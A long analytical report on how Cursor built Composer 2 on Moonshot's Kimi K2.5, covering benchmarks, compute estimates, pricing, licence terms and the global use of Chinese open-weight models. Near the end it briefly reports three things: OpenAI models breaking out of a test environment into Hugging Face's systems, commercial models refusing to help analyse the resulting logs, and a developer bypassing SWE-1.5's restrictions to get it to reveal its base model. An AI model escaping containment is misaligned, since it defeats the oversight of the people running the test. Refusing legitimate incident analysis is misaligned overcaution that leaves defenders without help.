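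CursorBench shows the largest gain but needs the most caution. Its tasks are more like ordinary programming work than those in public benchmarks, and because they are private, no developer can have trained on them by accident, as happens with public ones. But only Cursor can run the test, and Rush wrote that the company used it "throughout training and evaluation". Even if the model never trained on the tasks themselves, a team that checks its decisions against one benchmark for months will tend to choose whatever raises the score on it.

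An outside test confirms that the gain was large for some kinds of work. Vercel publishes results for coding agents on Next.js, its framework for building websites. In runs from April 2026, Composer 2 completed 57% of the tasks within four attempts and Kimi K2.5 completed 18%. When the agents also had the framework's documentation, the figures were 71% and 46%, so part of the difference was knowledge that Kimi K2.5 could get from the documentation. The two models also ran in different harnesses, Composer 2 in Cursor and Kimi K2.5 in the open-source agent OpenCode.

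OpenCode alone probably does not explain the low score, because Moonshot's next version, Kimi K2.6, scored 50% in the same harness in June, and 75% with the documentation. This is good evidence that Composer 2 was much better than its base at this kind of task. It also shows that Moonshot could close most of the gap within a few months by improving its own model.

Before Cursor trained it, Kimi K2.5 scored within a point of Cursor's previous model, Composer 1.5, on both public benchmarks in Cursor's harness. On those tests, switching to the new base let Cursor start Composer 2 at roughly the level where Composer 1.5 had finished. On CursorBench, the base was 8 points behind Composer 1.5.

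These tests cover only programming. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* reports that Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, argued in an interview that a model has limited room in its parameters and that using all of it for one task makes the model better and cheaper to run. If he is right, Cursor's training may have weakened some of Kimi K2.5's general abilities. Cursor has published no scores that would show whether it did.

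### Where the quarter comes from

eWeek reported Robinson's quarter as a share of all the computing behind the final model. The Decoder reported it as a quarter of the *pretraining*, which is a different claim and almost certainly a slip, since Cursor spent part of its computing on RL. Sanger's post mentioned "a 4x scale-up". If he meant that the finished model took four times as much computing as the base, the two men agree. If he meant that Cursor added four times as much as the base had taken, the base's share would be a fifth. Synopticon Research's *Moonshot Built the Engine. Cursor Sold the Car* (2026), an analysis from a small market-research site, works through both readings. A third is possible too: Sanger may have been comparing the RL run with Cursor's previous one.

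Cursor published no total for the operations, tokens or chip-hours it used, so nobody outside can check the fraction directly. A standard approximation gives an idea of the amounts:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

To process one token, a model performs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens, and the further 15 trillion for K2.5 bring the total to 30 trillion. With 32 billion active parameters, that gives:

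6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

If training Kimi K2.5 took a quarter of the total compute, Cursor used about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations for the other three quarters, and the whole model took about 2.3 × 10²⁵.

Cursor had 51 days between the release of Kimi K2.5 and the launch of Composer 2. To perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, it would have needed around 4,000 chips running continuously, if each managed a thousand trillion useful operations per second. That is possible, though a very large job for a company of Cursor's size.

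The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the base. If Cursor counted only the 15 trillion tokens that separate K2.5 from K2, the base took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and Cursor's part was 8.6 × 10²⁴, half the earlier estimate. Moonshot's final phase of training on long inputs used up to 700 billion tokens and adds about 2% to the full figure. Moonshot's RL could add more, but the company has not published the amount.

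RL is also hard to measure on the same scale as pretraining. Much of the computing goes into producing attempts at tasks, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token instead of the six that training takes, and chips generally run less efficiently when producing attempts than when training. Cursor's share of the total would therefore look larger if it measured chip-hours than if it counted operations. Operations aren't all equivalent either, because Cursor did part of the work with 4-bit numbers, and an operation on those takes much less chip time than one on the traditional 16-bit numbers.

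The figure also depends on which machines are counted. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the training of a family of models called Thomson 1, follows the European Union's guidelines, which allow developers to multiply the number of chips by their running time, top speed and average utilisation. Its totals include 32 extra chips in each RL stage that only ran a second model to score the attempts. Another developer might reasonably leave those out. Robinson did not say how Cursor had counted, and with so many defensible methods, "about a quarter" could be honest and still be far from another engineer's figure.

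### Why a share of computing is not a share of ability

Even an exact figure for Cursor's share of the computing would not show how much of Composer 2's skill came from Cursor, because improvement slows as training goes on. If each doubling of the computing reduces error by about the same amount, as Cursor found for its continued pretraining, then going from the base's total to four times that total adds two such reductions. The base's own training, counted from its first 10²¹ operations, went through more than twelve doublings. This is only an illustration, because RL aims at particular skills and does not follow the same curve, but it shows how three quarters of the computing can account for much less than three quarters of the progress.

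By Robinson's measure, Composer 1.5 was already more than half Cursor's. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reported that the company had scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model it had used for the first Composer, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining the base. The twentyfold increase raised the CursorBench score by 6.2 points and the Terminal-Bench score by 7.9. Composer 2 raised them by a further 17.1 and 13.8 points. Cursor changed the base, added continued pretraining and ran more RL all at once, so nobody can assign those gains to one cause, but RL on the old base had evidently not been enough.

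The two contributions also depend on each other, so they cannot be treated as separate shares that add up to 100%. Cursor's RL needs some attempts at a task to go better than others. A model with random parameters would fail every time and have nothing to learn from. Cursor's training worked because the base model could already solve some of the tasks.

The split is unusual by the standards of published research. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that the best share of compute for RL rose from about 20% to 28% as its models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. Those models are much smaller than Kimi K2.5, and Cursor's three quarters include continued pretraining, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Cursor might also depart from the best split because the study optimized a single budget, while Cursor had not paid for the pretraining. Once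 the base was available, it made sense for the company to keep training as long as the gains were worth its own money.

### Whether "wrapper" fits

Synopticon Research made the most detailed case for giving Moonshot the credit. It compared Moonshot's gains from Kimi K2 to K2.5 with Cursor's gains from K2.5 to Composer 2. Moonshot raised the Terminal-Bench score by 23.0 points and the SWE-bench Multilingual score by 25.7. Cursor raised them by 10.9 and 0.7, apparently using more computing power.

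The contrast is large, but the method favours Moonshot in two ways. It uses Moonshot's own scores for K2.5, which make Cursor's gain look smallest, and it leaves out CursorBench, where the gain was greatest. The analysis also includes the caveat that Moonshot's task was easier in one respect, because a model scoring 47% has more simple faults left to fix than one scoring 73%. Even so, the comparison refutes the idea that Cursor's three quarters of the computing produced three quarters of the ability.

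Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, by contrast, says the base provided general coding ability but "most gains come from post-training". Fireworks sells the service that Cursor used, so it has a reason to stress post-training. The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because any gain over Kimi K2.5 must come from what Cursor did afterwards. The only dispute is over how much of that gain came from RL and how much from continued pretraining, and Cursor has published no scores for the model between the two stages.

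The people closest to the work made more modest claims. Sanger credited the combination of a strong base, continued pretraining, RL and Fireworks' systems, and Rush ended his summary of the report by thanking the team behind Kimi K2.5. Moonshot also credited both companies in its congratulations. Neither company has said publicly that the other's part was minor, although readers could easily infer this from Robinson's fraction.

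Fynn's "just" therefore understates Cursor's work, and so does "wrapper" in its strict sense. A renamed model would not have scored 25 points higher than the original on one test and three times as high on another. In its loose sense, "wrapper" is somewhat fair on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Kimi K2.5 was already close to Composer 2 by Moonshot's figures, but hardly fair on the long, vaguely described tasks that Cursor trained for.

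It is less clear whether Kimi K2.5 in particular was essential. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that its next model used the same Kimi checkpoint, which suggests that Cursor was satisfied with the base but not that it had no alternative. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 were available, and each beat Kimi K2.5 on some of Cursor's tests. Without any recent open-weight model, Cursor would have had to pretrain one itself or continue with the base of Composer 1.5, on which twenty times as much RL had produced a score of only 44.2 on CursorBench.

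## How open weights help smaller companies compete, and who gets paid

Delangue's first conclusion in March was that open source is the greatest enabler of competition. Cursor is a good test of this, because Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied Cursor and competed with it. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 as the base for a model it could sell for much less than theirs. It is harder to establish what Moonshot AI received in return.

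### Composer 2's prices

Cursor sold Composer 2 in a standard version and a faster one that it described as equally intelligent. The standard version's output price was $2.50. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* lists it as $1.50, probably because of a mix-up with the fast version's input price.

The table compares Cursor's own figures with rival prices listed at launch in The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*, and with the Composer 1.5 price reported by VentureBeat. The last column gives the cost of a hypothetical job in which the model reads a million tokens and writes 50,000, ignoring discounts for repeated input.

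| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.63 |
| Composer 2 Fast | $1.50 | $7.50 | $1.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $3.25 |
| Composer 1.5 | $3.50 | $17.50 | $4.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $6.25 |

The tenfold price gap with Opus 4.6 applies only to the standard version, and the fast version was the default. Opus cost a little over three times as much as the fast version, and GPT-5.4 cost up to twice as much. OpenAI charged more for long inputs, at $5 and $22.50, which would bring GPT-5.4 close to Opus in price.

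Prices per token are a rough guide to what a task costs, since some models write far more than others to finish the same job. Models also split text into tokens differently. Cursor noted that Anthropic's tokens are about 15% smaller, so the same text takes roughly 18% more of them, which makes Opus slightly more expensive than the table suggests.

The prices don't show what Composer 2 cost Cursor to run. Cursor charged 86% less for it than for Composer 1.5, released only a month earlier. With Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi checkpoint, Cursor kept the standard price but doubled the fast price to $3 and $15, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Since the base was the same, the increase probably had more to do with what customers would pay than with running costs.

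### What a model of its own does for Cursor's margins

The Information reported that Cursor had a gross margin of minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026. This means that for every dollar of revenue, Cursor spent about $1.23 on the direct costs of providing its service.

When a Cursor user chooses Claude, Cursor pays Anthropic a price that includes Anthropic's margin. Suppose a subscriber on a $20 monthly plan runs the example job ten times. With Opus, those jobs would cost Cursor $62.50 at list prices. With Composer 2 Fast, they come to $18.75 at the price Cursor charges, but Cursor only pays for the computing, which should cost less than that if the price includes any margin. Cursor therefore saves money when a user switches from Claude to Composer, and Anthropic loses a sale.

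By April 2026 Cursor's gross margin had turned slightly positive. TechCrunch's *Sources*, a report based on unnamed insiders, credited Composer and Cursor's ability to use cheaper models "like China's Kimi". Kimi therefore helped Cursor both as the base of Composer 2 and as an inexpensive model it could use directly.

Large corporate buyers, who are less likely to leave for a competitor, had also come to provide about 60% of revenue, according to TechBriefly (2026), and Cursor was already earning a positive margin on them. The first Composer had been available throughout the loss-making quarter, so Cursor having its own model had not been enough by itself to prevent a loss.

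The Information also cites Cursor as a startup that counts part of its spending on running models as marketing. This improves the gross margin without reducing the overall loss. Companies usually leave training costs out of gross margin too, so a positive gross margin does not mean that revenue from Composer 2 had covered the cost of developing it.

Starting from an open base saves a company the cost of pretraining, though computing may be the smaller part of that saving. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* cites a CNBC report, based on a single unnamed source, that training Kimi K2 cost about $4.6 million. That figure is plausible for the chip time of one run. Training Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run needs about two million chip-hours, which cost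 $4 million at $2 an hour.

Cursor could easily have afforded that, but the figure leaves out failed experiments, data preparation, and the salaries of people who know how to train a trillion-parameter model. Cursor mainly saved time and avoided the risk of a failed first attempt.

A much smaller company would save the same pretraining cost, but might not be able to afford the further training Cursor did. If Lee Robinson's fraction is right, that training took three times as much computing as training the base model. Open weights helped Cursor compete with its suppliers, but it still wanted more computing than it had. When it joined SpaceX in August, Cursor said the deal gave it access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips, which it would use to build stronger models that were cheaper to run.

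### The Kimi K2.5 licence

The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell a piece of software, provided that copies carry the copyright notice. Moonshot AI added one condition for Kimi K2.5, which a Hacker News commenter quoted when the model appeared in January. If a commercial product uses the model "or any derivative works thereof" and has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, the company behind it must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5' on the user interface". Moonshot had used the same clause for Kimi K2 in July 2025.

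Under the licence, companies can use the model without paying a fee, asking permission or publishing their own version. The clause plainly allows commercial products and regulates only how the largest ones credit the model. Some of Cursor's critics claimed in March that Moonshot's terms ruled out commercial use, deepakness reported, but they were wrong.

Cursor's annualized revenue passed $2 billion in February, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the revenue limit. Its user numbers don't matter, because exceeding either limit is enough. Composer 2 is also a derivative work in any ordinary sense, since Cursor made it by changing Kimi K2.5's parameters.

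The relevant product is more plausibly the whole editor than Composer 2 alone, because customers get the model as part of the editor and pay for the two together. The words "Kimi K2.5" should therefore have appeared in Cursor's interface under the public licence. Cursor could argue that only Composer 2 counts, in which case the model would have to bring in about 12% of Cursor's revenue to reach the limit. Cursor has not published the model's share.

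Aman Sanger apologized for leaving Kimi out of the launch post, but naming the base model in a blog post would not satisfy the clause, which concerns the interface that customers use. The Decoder had suggested in 2025 that Moonshot might have written the clause because American companies were using Chinese models without saying so. If so, the clause was meant for cases like Composer 2.

### The dispute over permission

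Moonshot employees posted about Composer 2's tokenizer as well as the licence, then later deleted the posts. A tokenizer splits text into tokens. A model's parameters are fitted to a particular set of tokens, so a developer who continues training someone else's model normally keeps its tokenizer. A match between Composer 2's tokenizer and Kimi's is good evidence of a common origin, but not proof, because anyone can copy a published tokenizer. A match also doesn't show whether Cursor had permission.

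When the posts disappeared, some people speculated that Cursor had quickly paid for a licence. deepakness thought it was a misunderstanding, because Cursor already had the rights through Fireworks AI and the Moonshot employees did not know this.

Moonshot's official statement about an authorized partnership, which Willison reproduced, is consistent with both versions. The employees may also have been right that Cursor never approached Moonshot, because a company that gets its rights from a host doesn't need to contact the model's developer.

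The statement leaves out when the partnership began, whether Cursor was a party to it or only a customer of Fireworks, and whether anyone paid Moonshot. It also doesn't mention the display clause. A copyright owner can offer the same model to different companies on different terms, so Moonshot may have exempted Fireworks' customers from having to show the name.

Contracts with hosts can also be stricter than the public licence. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers from using them to build or improve competing products. Under terms like those, Cursor might not have been able to make Composer 2.

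Fireworks had run copies of the model during Cursor's reinforcement learning, so it knew about the project well before the launch. That makes an earlier agreement somewhat more likely than one arranged overnight, but none of the three companies has published a contract. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor, so it is very unlikely to bring a legal claim against the company later.

### Where the money goes

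The 36Kr essay that treated the affair calmly compared it to a clothing supply chain. A shopper buys a shirt from a brand that may not have woven the cloth or sewn the shirt, and few people would call that fraud. Programmers who use Composer 2 pay Cursor, which pays Fireworks for machines and the software that runs on them. Whether Fireworks pays Moonshot is unknown.

The comparison works well for the division of labour but less well for payment. A mill sells its cloth by the metre, so it earns more when the brand sells more shirts. Moonshot's published weights cost almost nothing to copy, and Moonshot gets a share of later sales only if a contract provides for one. The display clause offers publicity instead, like a jacket tag that names the maker of the waterproof lining. In Cursor's case, Moonshot got that publicity only because a user intercepted the editor's traffic.

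Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March, according to 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. That was about a twentieth of Cursor's. But Cursor had recently been spending more than it took in, and much of that spending went to suppliers of closed models.

Moonshot sells access to its models directly through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the models. 李 (2026) reported in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* that this access brought in more than 70% of Moonshot's revenue by June. Moonshot also sells subscriptions to its chatbot and coding tools.

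Giving away the weights does not seem to have hurt these sales. TechNode (2026) reported in February that Kimi K2.5 had earned more in about 20 days than the whole company earned in 2025, and that revenue from abroad had overtaken revenue from China. *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) puts recurring revenue at $200 million in April and $300 million in June. By August it had passed $1 billion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 杨 (2026) in *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入*.

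Attention from Composer 2 may have contributed to the spring growth, but Moonshot also released a new model in April, so the two effects can't be separated. The figures may also be ambiguous, because Chinese AI companies use "ARR" both for steady subscription income and for a recent period's total sales projected over a year, according to 晚点LatePost.

One reason for Moonshot to publish its weights is that it lacks the machines to serve everyone itself. It stopped taking new subscriptions three days after announcing Kimi K3 in July. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, says an open release unlocks "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Hosts such as Fireworks buy the chips and find the customers. Moonshot gains users it could not have served, but earns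 nothing from them unless the hosts agree to pay.

### Whether developers of open models will take a cut

One prediction is that developers of open models will start charging the companies that profit from them. There is also a worry that they will stop publishing their models if others use them without credit. Moonshot's next licence is the best evidence on both.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a much larger and more capable model, on 27 July 2026. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the company no longer described its licence as a modified MIT licence and consistently called the model "open weight" instead of open source.

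Moonshot AI's new licence for K3 keeps the display clause and its thresholds, and adds a condition for companies that sell "Model as a Service". These companies, such as Fireworks, let customers run or fine-tune a model with real control over its inputs, parameters or training data. They must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if they and their affiliates together have revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve months. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, called that limit "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it.

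The licence itself sets no fee. In August, China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what the three companies earned from K3 on their clouds. The talks were at an early stage. According to Outlook Business, Moonshot had reportedly signed similar agreements with smaller platforms, and the Chinese IT company Chinasoft had publicly confirmed one.

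Collecting a share of revenue from a large cloud company is also complicated. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an analysis by Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), explains that big customers often buy many services in one discounted contract, so Moonshot and the cloud company have to agree how much of the payment is for Kimi. Moonshot would also need to audit how many tokens the cloud company had sold, while the cloud company has to protect its customers' data. If clouds sold $1 billion of Kimi services a year, a 30% share would bring Moonshot $300 million, and Moonshot wouldn't have to pay for the machines.

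The K3 licence imposes few obligations on companies like Cursor. A product that uses the model only within particular features or a harness does not count as Model as a Service. Customers of a Moonshot-certified host are exempt from both the separate agreement and the display clause. Another company could therefore do with K3 what Cursor did with K2.5 without paying Moonshot directly or mentioning Kimi, as long as it used a certified host.

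The condition could apply to Cursor if Cursor ran K3 on its own machines. It also covers companies whose affiliates sell access to models, and Cursor's owner, SpaceX, sells access to its Grok models.

These terms suggest that Moonshot cared more about payment than credit. It waived the display clause for customers of the hosts it has certified, whereas a developer mainly upset about hidden use would have tightened it. Uncredited use has so far not discouraged Moonshot from releasing open weights, although its releases now come with more conditions. K3 followed four months after the dispute, and 钛媒体's *Kimi 半年三次道歉* describes its successor, K3.1 Pro, as open-weight too.

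腾讯科技 reports that Alibaba's new licence for Qwen models requires large "AI Work Assistant" businesses, including makers of standalone coding tools, to get separate commercial permission. A company of Cursor's size that built on a model under this licence might have to negotiate with Alibaba, even if it didn't sell access to the model itself.

Other Chinese developers still let companies use their weights for free. DeepSeek released V4 Pro under the standard MIT licence, and Tencent and StepFun have published recent models under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. DeepSeek nevertheless reached annualized revenue of more than $1 billion, almost all of it from selling access to its own models, according to 钛媒体.

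This competition limits what Moonshot can charge. 腾讯科技 regards 30% as the most a developer can ask while its model is ahead, because customers can move to a cheaper or less restricted model as soon as one catches up. Product companies still face the risk that hosts will pass the fee on to them. When Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison found that most of the seven providers on the marketplace OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot, $3 for input and $15 for output. Companies with different costs would normally set different prices, though 腾讯科技 found no evidence that Moonshot had fixed them. If the hosts of an open model stop undercutting one another, a company like Cursor loses part of the advantage of using that model instead of buying from Anthropic or OpenAI.

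## Whether Chinese open-weight models shape AI worldwide

When Delangue called Chinese open source the biggest force shaping the global AI stack, he could have meant that people download Chinese models more than others, run them more, or build more products on them, or that these models are the most capable. None of these guarantees the others. For example, one download could come from a student who never opens the model again or from a company that runs it for millions of customers.

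### Downloads

The most widely cited download statistics come from Hugging Face, Delangue's own company. On 17 March 2026, two days before Cursor launched Composer 2, Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models had made up 41% of downloads from its site over the past year, the largest share of any country. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of popular new models on the same site, put China's share at 44.2% and the United States' at 27.9%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then pulled further ahead. All three rely at least partly on Hugging Face's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent sources would provide.

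Much of China's lead comes from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Google's open models had 418 million downloads so far that year, and Meta's had 227 million.

These numbers are weak evidence about models like Kimi K2.5. The median downloaded model had 406 million parameters in 2025, according to Hugging Face, and Kimi K2.5 has more than 2,500 times as many. Models that small mostly do background jobs such as search, tagging and document processing. Automated software tests also download the same small models repeatedly, which inflates the counts. Of the more than two million models on the site, 200 account for almost half of all downloads, so a few popular models can shift a country's share.

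Model size explains only part of the difference in downloads. Hugging Face also cites a comparison of the ten most downloaded models in each size class, in which the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the median model with more than 100 billion. 钛媒体 reported that Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter successor to K2.5, had more than 1.15 million downloads in a month by late July. That is a lot for a model few people can run at home, but Qwen's total is over 400 times as large.

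Hugging Face found that developers tend to use models from their own region most, so part of China's share probably reflects the size of its own developer community rather than use abroad. But the share also leaves out some downloads of Chinese models. Independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, and many of them compress or repackage models that larger companies trained, including Chinese ones.

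Delangue repeated the claim in the summer. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* reports that he told CNBC China was winning the AI race and cited the 41% share of downloads. The March report has the same number, so this looks like the same statistic and not new evidence. He also said in the interview that China dominates open models. That claim is narrower than his March post, and the download figures support it. The figures can't test the March claim because they leave out models that nobody can download, such as Claude and GPT.

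### Use

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers send requests to models from dozens of companies through a single connection. Its published counts of the tokens each model handles are the best public record of how people use models after choosing them.

In December 2025, OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z published Aubakirova's *State of AI*, a study of 100 trillion tokens. It found that Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peak in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025). They averaged 13% over 2025. Closed models still handled about 70% of the traffic.

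By November 2026 the position had reversed. In the week ending 22 November, the marketplace handled 210 trillion tokens, and six of its nine most used models were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Those six handled 111 trillion tokens, and the three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion. This comparison leaves out the 80 trillion tokens handled by models outside the top nine, whose nationality Yicai Global does not give. Even if all of those models were American, the American total would be 99 trillion, still less than the total for the six Chinese models.

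Yicai Global counts 30 weeks in a row in which Chinese models led on OpenRouter, so the run began in the week ending 3 May. The top model changes much more often. In the first week of September, Tencent's Hy4-preview led with 14.7 trillion tokens, up 379% from the week before, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. By late November, the Chinese lead came largely from one very cheap model, a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which was handling 65 trillion tokens, almost a third of all OpenRouter traffic.

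American models were still ahead in customer spending. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models, including some American ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, increased their share of tokens from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the last week of November 2026. Closed models still received nearly three quarters of customer spending. If about 74% of spending went to 22% of the tokens, customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones.

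Agents account for some of the difference. An agent re-reads its instructions, files and earlier results at every step, so input made up 99% of the tokens that agents used in October. Requests from agents averaged 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests from people. By November, agents made 21% of the requests but used 79% of the tokens. Developers who run agents therefore have a strong reason to pick a cheap model, and each developer who does adds far more to the token count than someone typing questions to an expensive model.

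Spending on programming is especially relevant to Composer 2. Writing software to a given specification is the largest category on OpenRouter, with 16.2% of all spending. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that category in November, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026). Kimi was selling well against the best closed models for work that customers pay a lot for, but developers still spent more than twice as much on Claude Opus 5.5.

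Chinese models can also affect prices for people who never use them. Roger Sheng, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told 陈 that American developers were also trying to cut the cost of tokens. On OpenRouter, paid tokens grew 52-fold between January and November while spending grew 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell by 84%. Competition may have caused some of that drop, but the average also falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no company changes its prices.

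OpenRouter acknowledges that it "isn't the whole market". Its figures leave out everything that customers buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or the large cloud companies, and everything people do in consumer apps such as ChatGPT. People who sign up for OpenRouter want to be able to switch between models, and are probably more sensitive to price than a bank with a yearly contract. The figures can also miss use of Chinese models, such as when a company runs Qwen on its own machines or a Cursor user's request goes to Composer 2 on Fireworks' servers.

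Less systematic evidence of use points the same way. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that American companies were already moving routine work to cheaper Chinese models. It quoted an investor who expected open models to eventually handle 95% of businesses' requests, with the rest going to OpenAI or Anthropic. The investor has money at stake, but the reasoning is sound, because summarizing documents or extracting data from them rarely requires the most capable model.

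### Serving as a base for other products

Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 belongs in this category, where the evidence is hardest to add up because companies seldom have to name the models their products are built on. Lists of American users also tend to mix companies that train a Chinese model further and sell the result, as Cursor did, with companies that run one unchanged for a particular job.

Most of the known examples come from three articles. The newsletter post *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley* (recodechinaai, 2025) appeared just after Cursor released its first Composer. 钛媒体 published its list in July 2026. NetEase's *Cursor 套壳、Cloudflare 上架、老黄邀请，中国模型杀进了硅谷的 AI 供应链* (2026) is dated 28 September, but its publisher, Founder Park, first released it on 23 March, in the week of the Composer 2 affair, so it is not evidence of what had happened by the autumn.

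| American company and product | Chinese model | What the company does with it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Trains all of it further | Both companies confirm it |
| actAVA AI, Cura 1T | Kimi K2.6 | Trains a small add-on | Stated in the company's paper |
| Cognition, SWE-1.5 | GLM-4.6, suspected | Trains it further | Company confirms only an "open-source" base |
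| Cursor, first Composer | Unknown; DeepSeek suspected | Trains it further | Users' observations |
| Airbnb, customer service agent | Qwen | Runs it with other models | Statement by its chief executive |
| Cloudflare, security review | Kimi K2.5 | Runs it, and sells access | Company blog post |
| Social Capital, internal work | Kimi K2 | Runs it | Statement by its co-founder |

Apart from Composer 2, the clearest case of a product built on a Chinese model is Cura 1T, a healthcare model from the American startup actAVA AI. The company states in its July paper and on the product page that it trained Cura 1T on top of Kimi K2.6. 钛媒体 contrasts this openness with Cursor's silence four months earlier. The comparison shows that at least one American company, even in a cautious industry, expected that a Chinese base would not hurt its sales. It doesn't establish the general change in attitudes that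 the article suggests, because the two companies have different customers.

actAVA's training was also far lighter than Cursor's. It used a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix *W*, the method uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*,

where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one. Only *A* and *B* change during training. If *W* has 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns, it contains 49 million numbers. With the "rank" of 32 that actAVA chose, *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, so together they contain 448,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. 钛媒体 puts the total that actAVA trained in the tens of millions, well under a hundredth of 1% of Kimi K2.6's parameters.

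A small correction can still change a model's behaviour a lot. In actAVA's own tests, Cura 1T beat GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five of six sets of medical questions. Nearly all of its knowledge must still come from Moonshot, which makes it a purer example of Chinese influence than Composer 2, though a much less important product. A paper and a price list show that actAVA is offering the model, but not how many hospitals or insurers have bought it.

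The evidence is weaker for SWE-1.5, a programming model released in October 2025 by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Cognition wrote that it had selected "a strong open-source model as the base", which rules out training from scratch, but it did not name the model. recodechinaai reports that a developer bypassed SWE-1.5's restrictions and got it to output that it was built on GLM, from Zhipu AI. A partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures also thought it seemed to be a customized GLM-4.6. But a model's output about its own origin is poor evidence, because models learn from text generated by other models and often give the wrong name, particularly when pressed for an answer. GLM is a plausible but unconfirmed base for SWE-1.5.

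Users also suspected that the first Composer was built on a Chinese model. An investor reported that its reasoning had switched to Chinese and that he could not get it back to English, and a developer thought it split text into tokens exactly as DeepSeek's models do. Reasoning in Chinese is weak evidence of a Chinese base, since reinforcement learning can make any multilingual model mix languages. A tokenizer match, if real, would be stronger evidence that Composer was built on a DeepSeek model.

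Airbnb, Cloudflare and Social Capital are well-documented users of Chinese open-weight models. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company "relies a lot" on Qwen for a customer service agent that combines 13 models. Chamath Palihapitiya of the investment firm Social Capital moved a large amount of work to Kimi K2 because it was cheaper and performed better. He ran it on chips from Groq, in which Social Capital had invested, so he had a reason to praise the combination.

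Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering websites, gave the most specific numbers. According to NetEase, Cloudflare's security review agent processed more than 7 billion tokens a day. The agent cost about $2.4 million a year with a mid-priced closed model, and switching to Kimi K2.5 cut that by 77%, to around $550,000. The saving is large enough to explain why other companies would switch without any interest in China or in open models as such. However, Cloudflare began selling access to Kimi K2.5 that week, and the figure was good advertising for that service.

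Companies sometimes choose Chinese models for reasons other than price. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs, commercial American models refused because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran Zhipu AI's GLM 5.2 on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. "We defended ourselves with an open model," Delangue told CBS, as The Next Web reported. The advantage came from having the weights, so an American open-weight model might have worked as well.

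The Star's *China steals a march on US in tech title race* (2025) also lists Nvidia, the AI search company Perplexity and Stanford University as American users of Qwen, but only for "some of their work", which could mean anything from an experiment to a main product. Nearly 200 American startups asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to Chen and Li in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Companies have little reason to sign such a request unless they use these models or expect to, so it is better evidence of broad demand than any list of examples.

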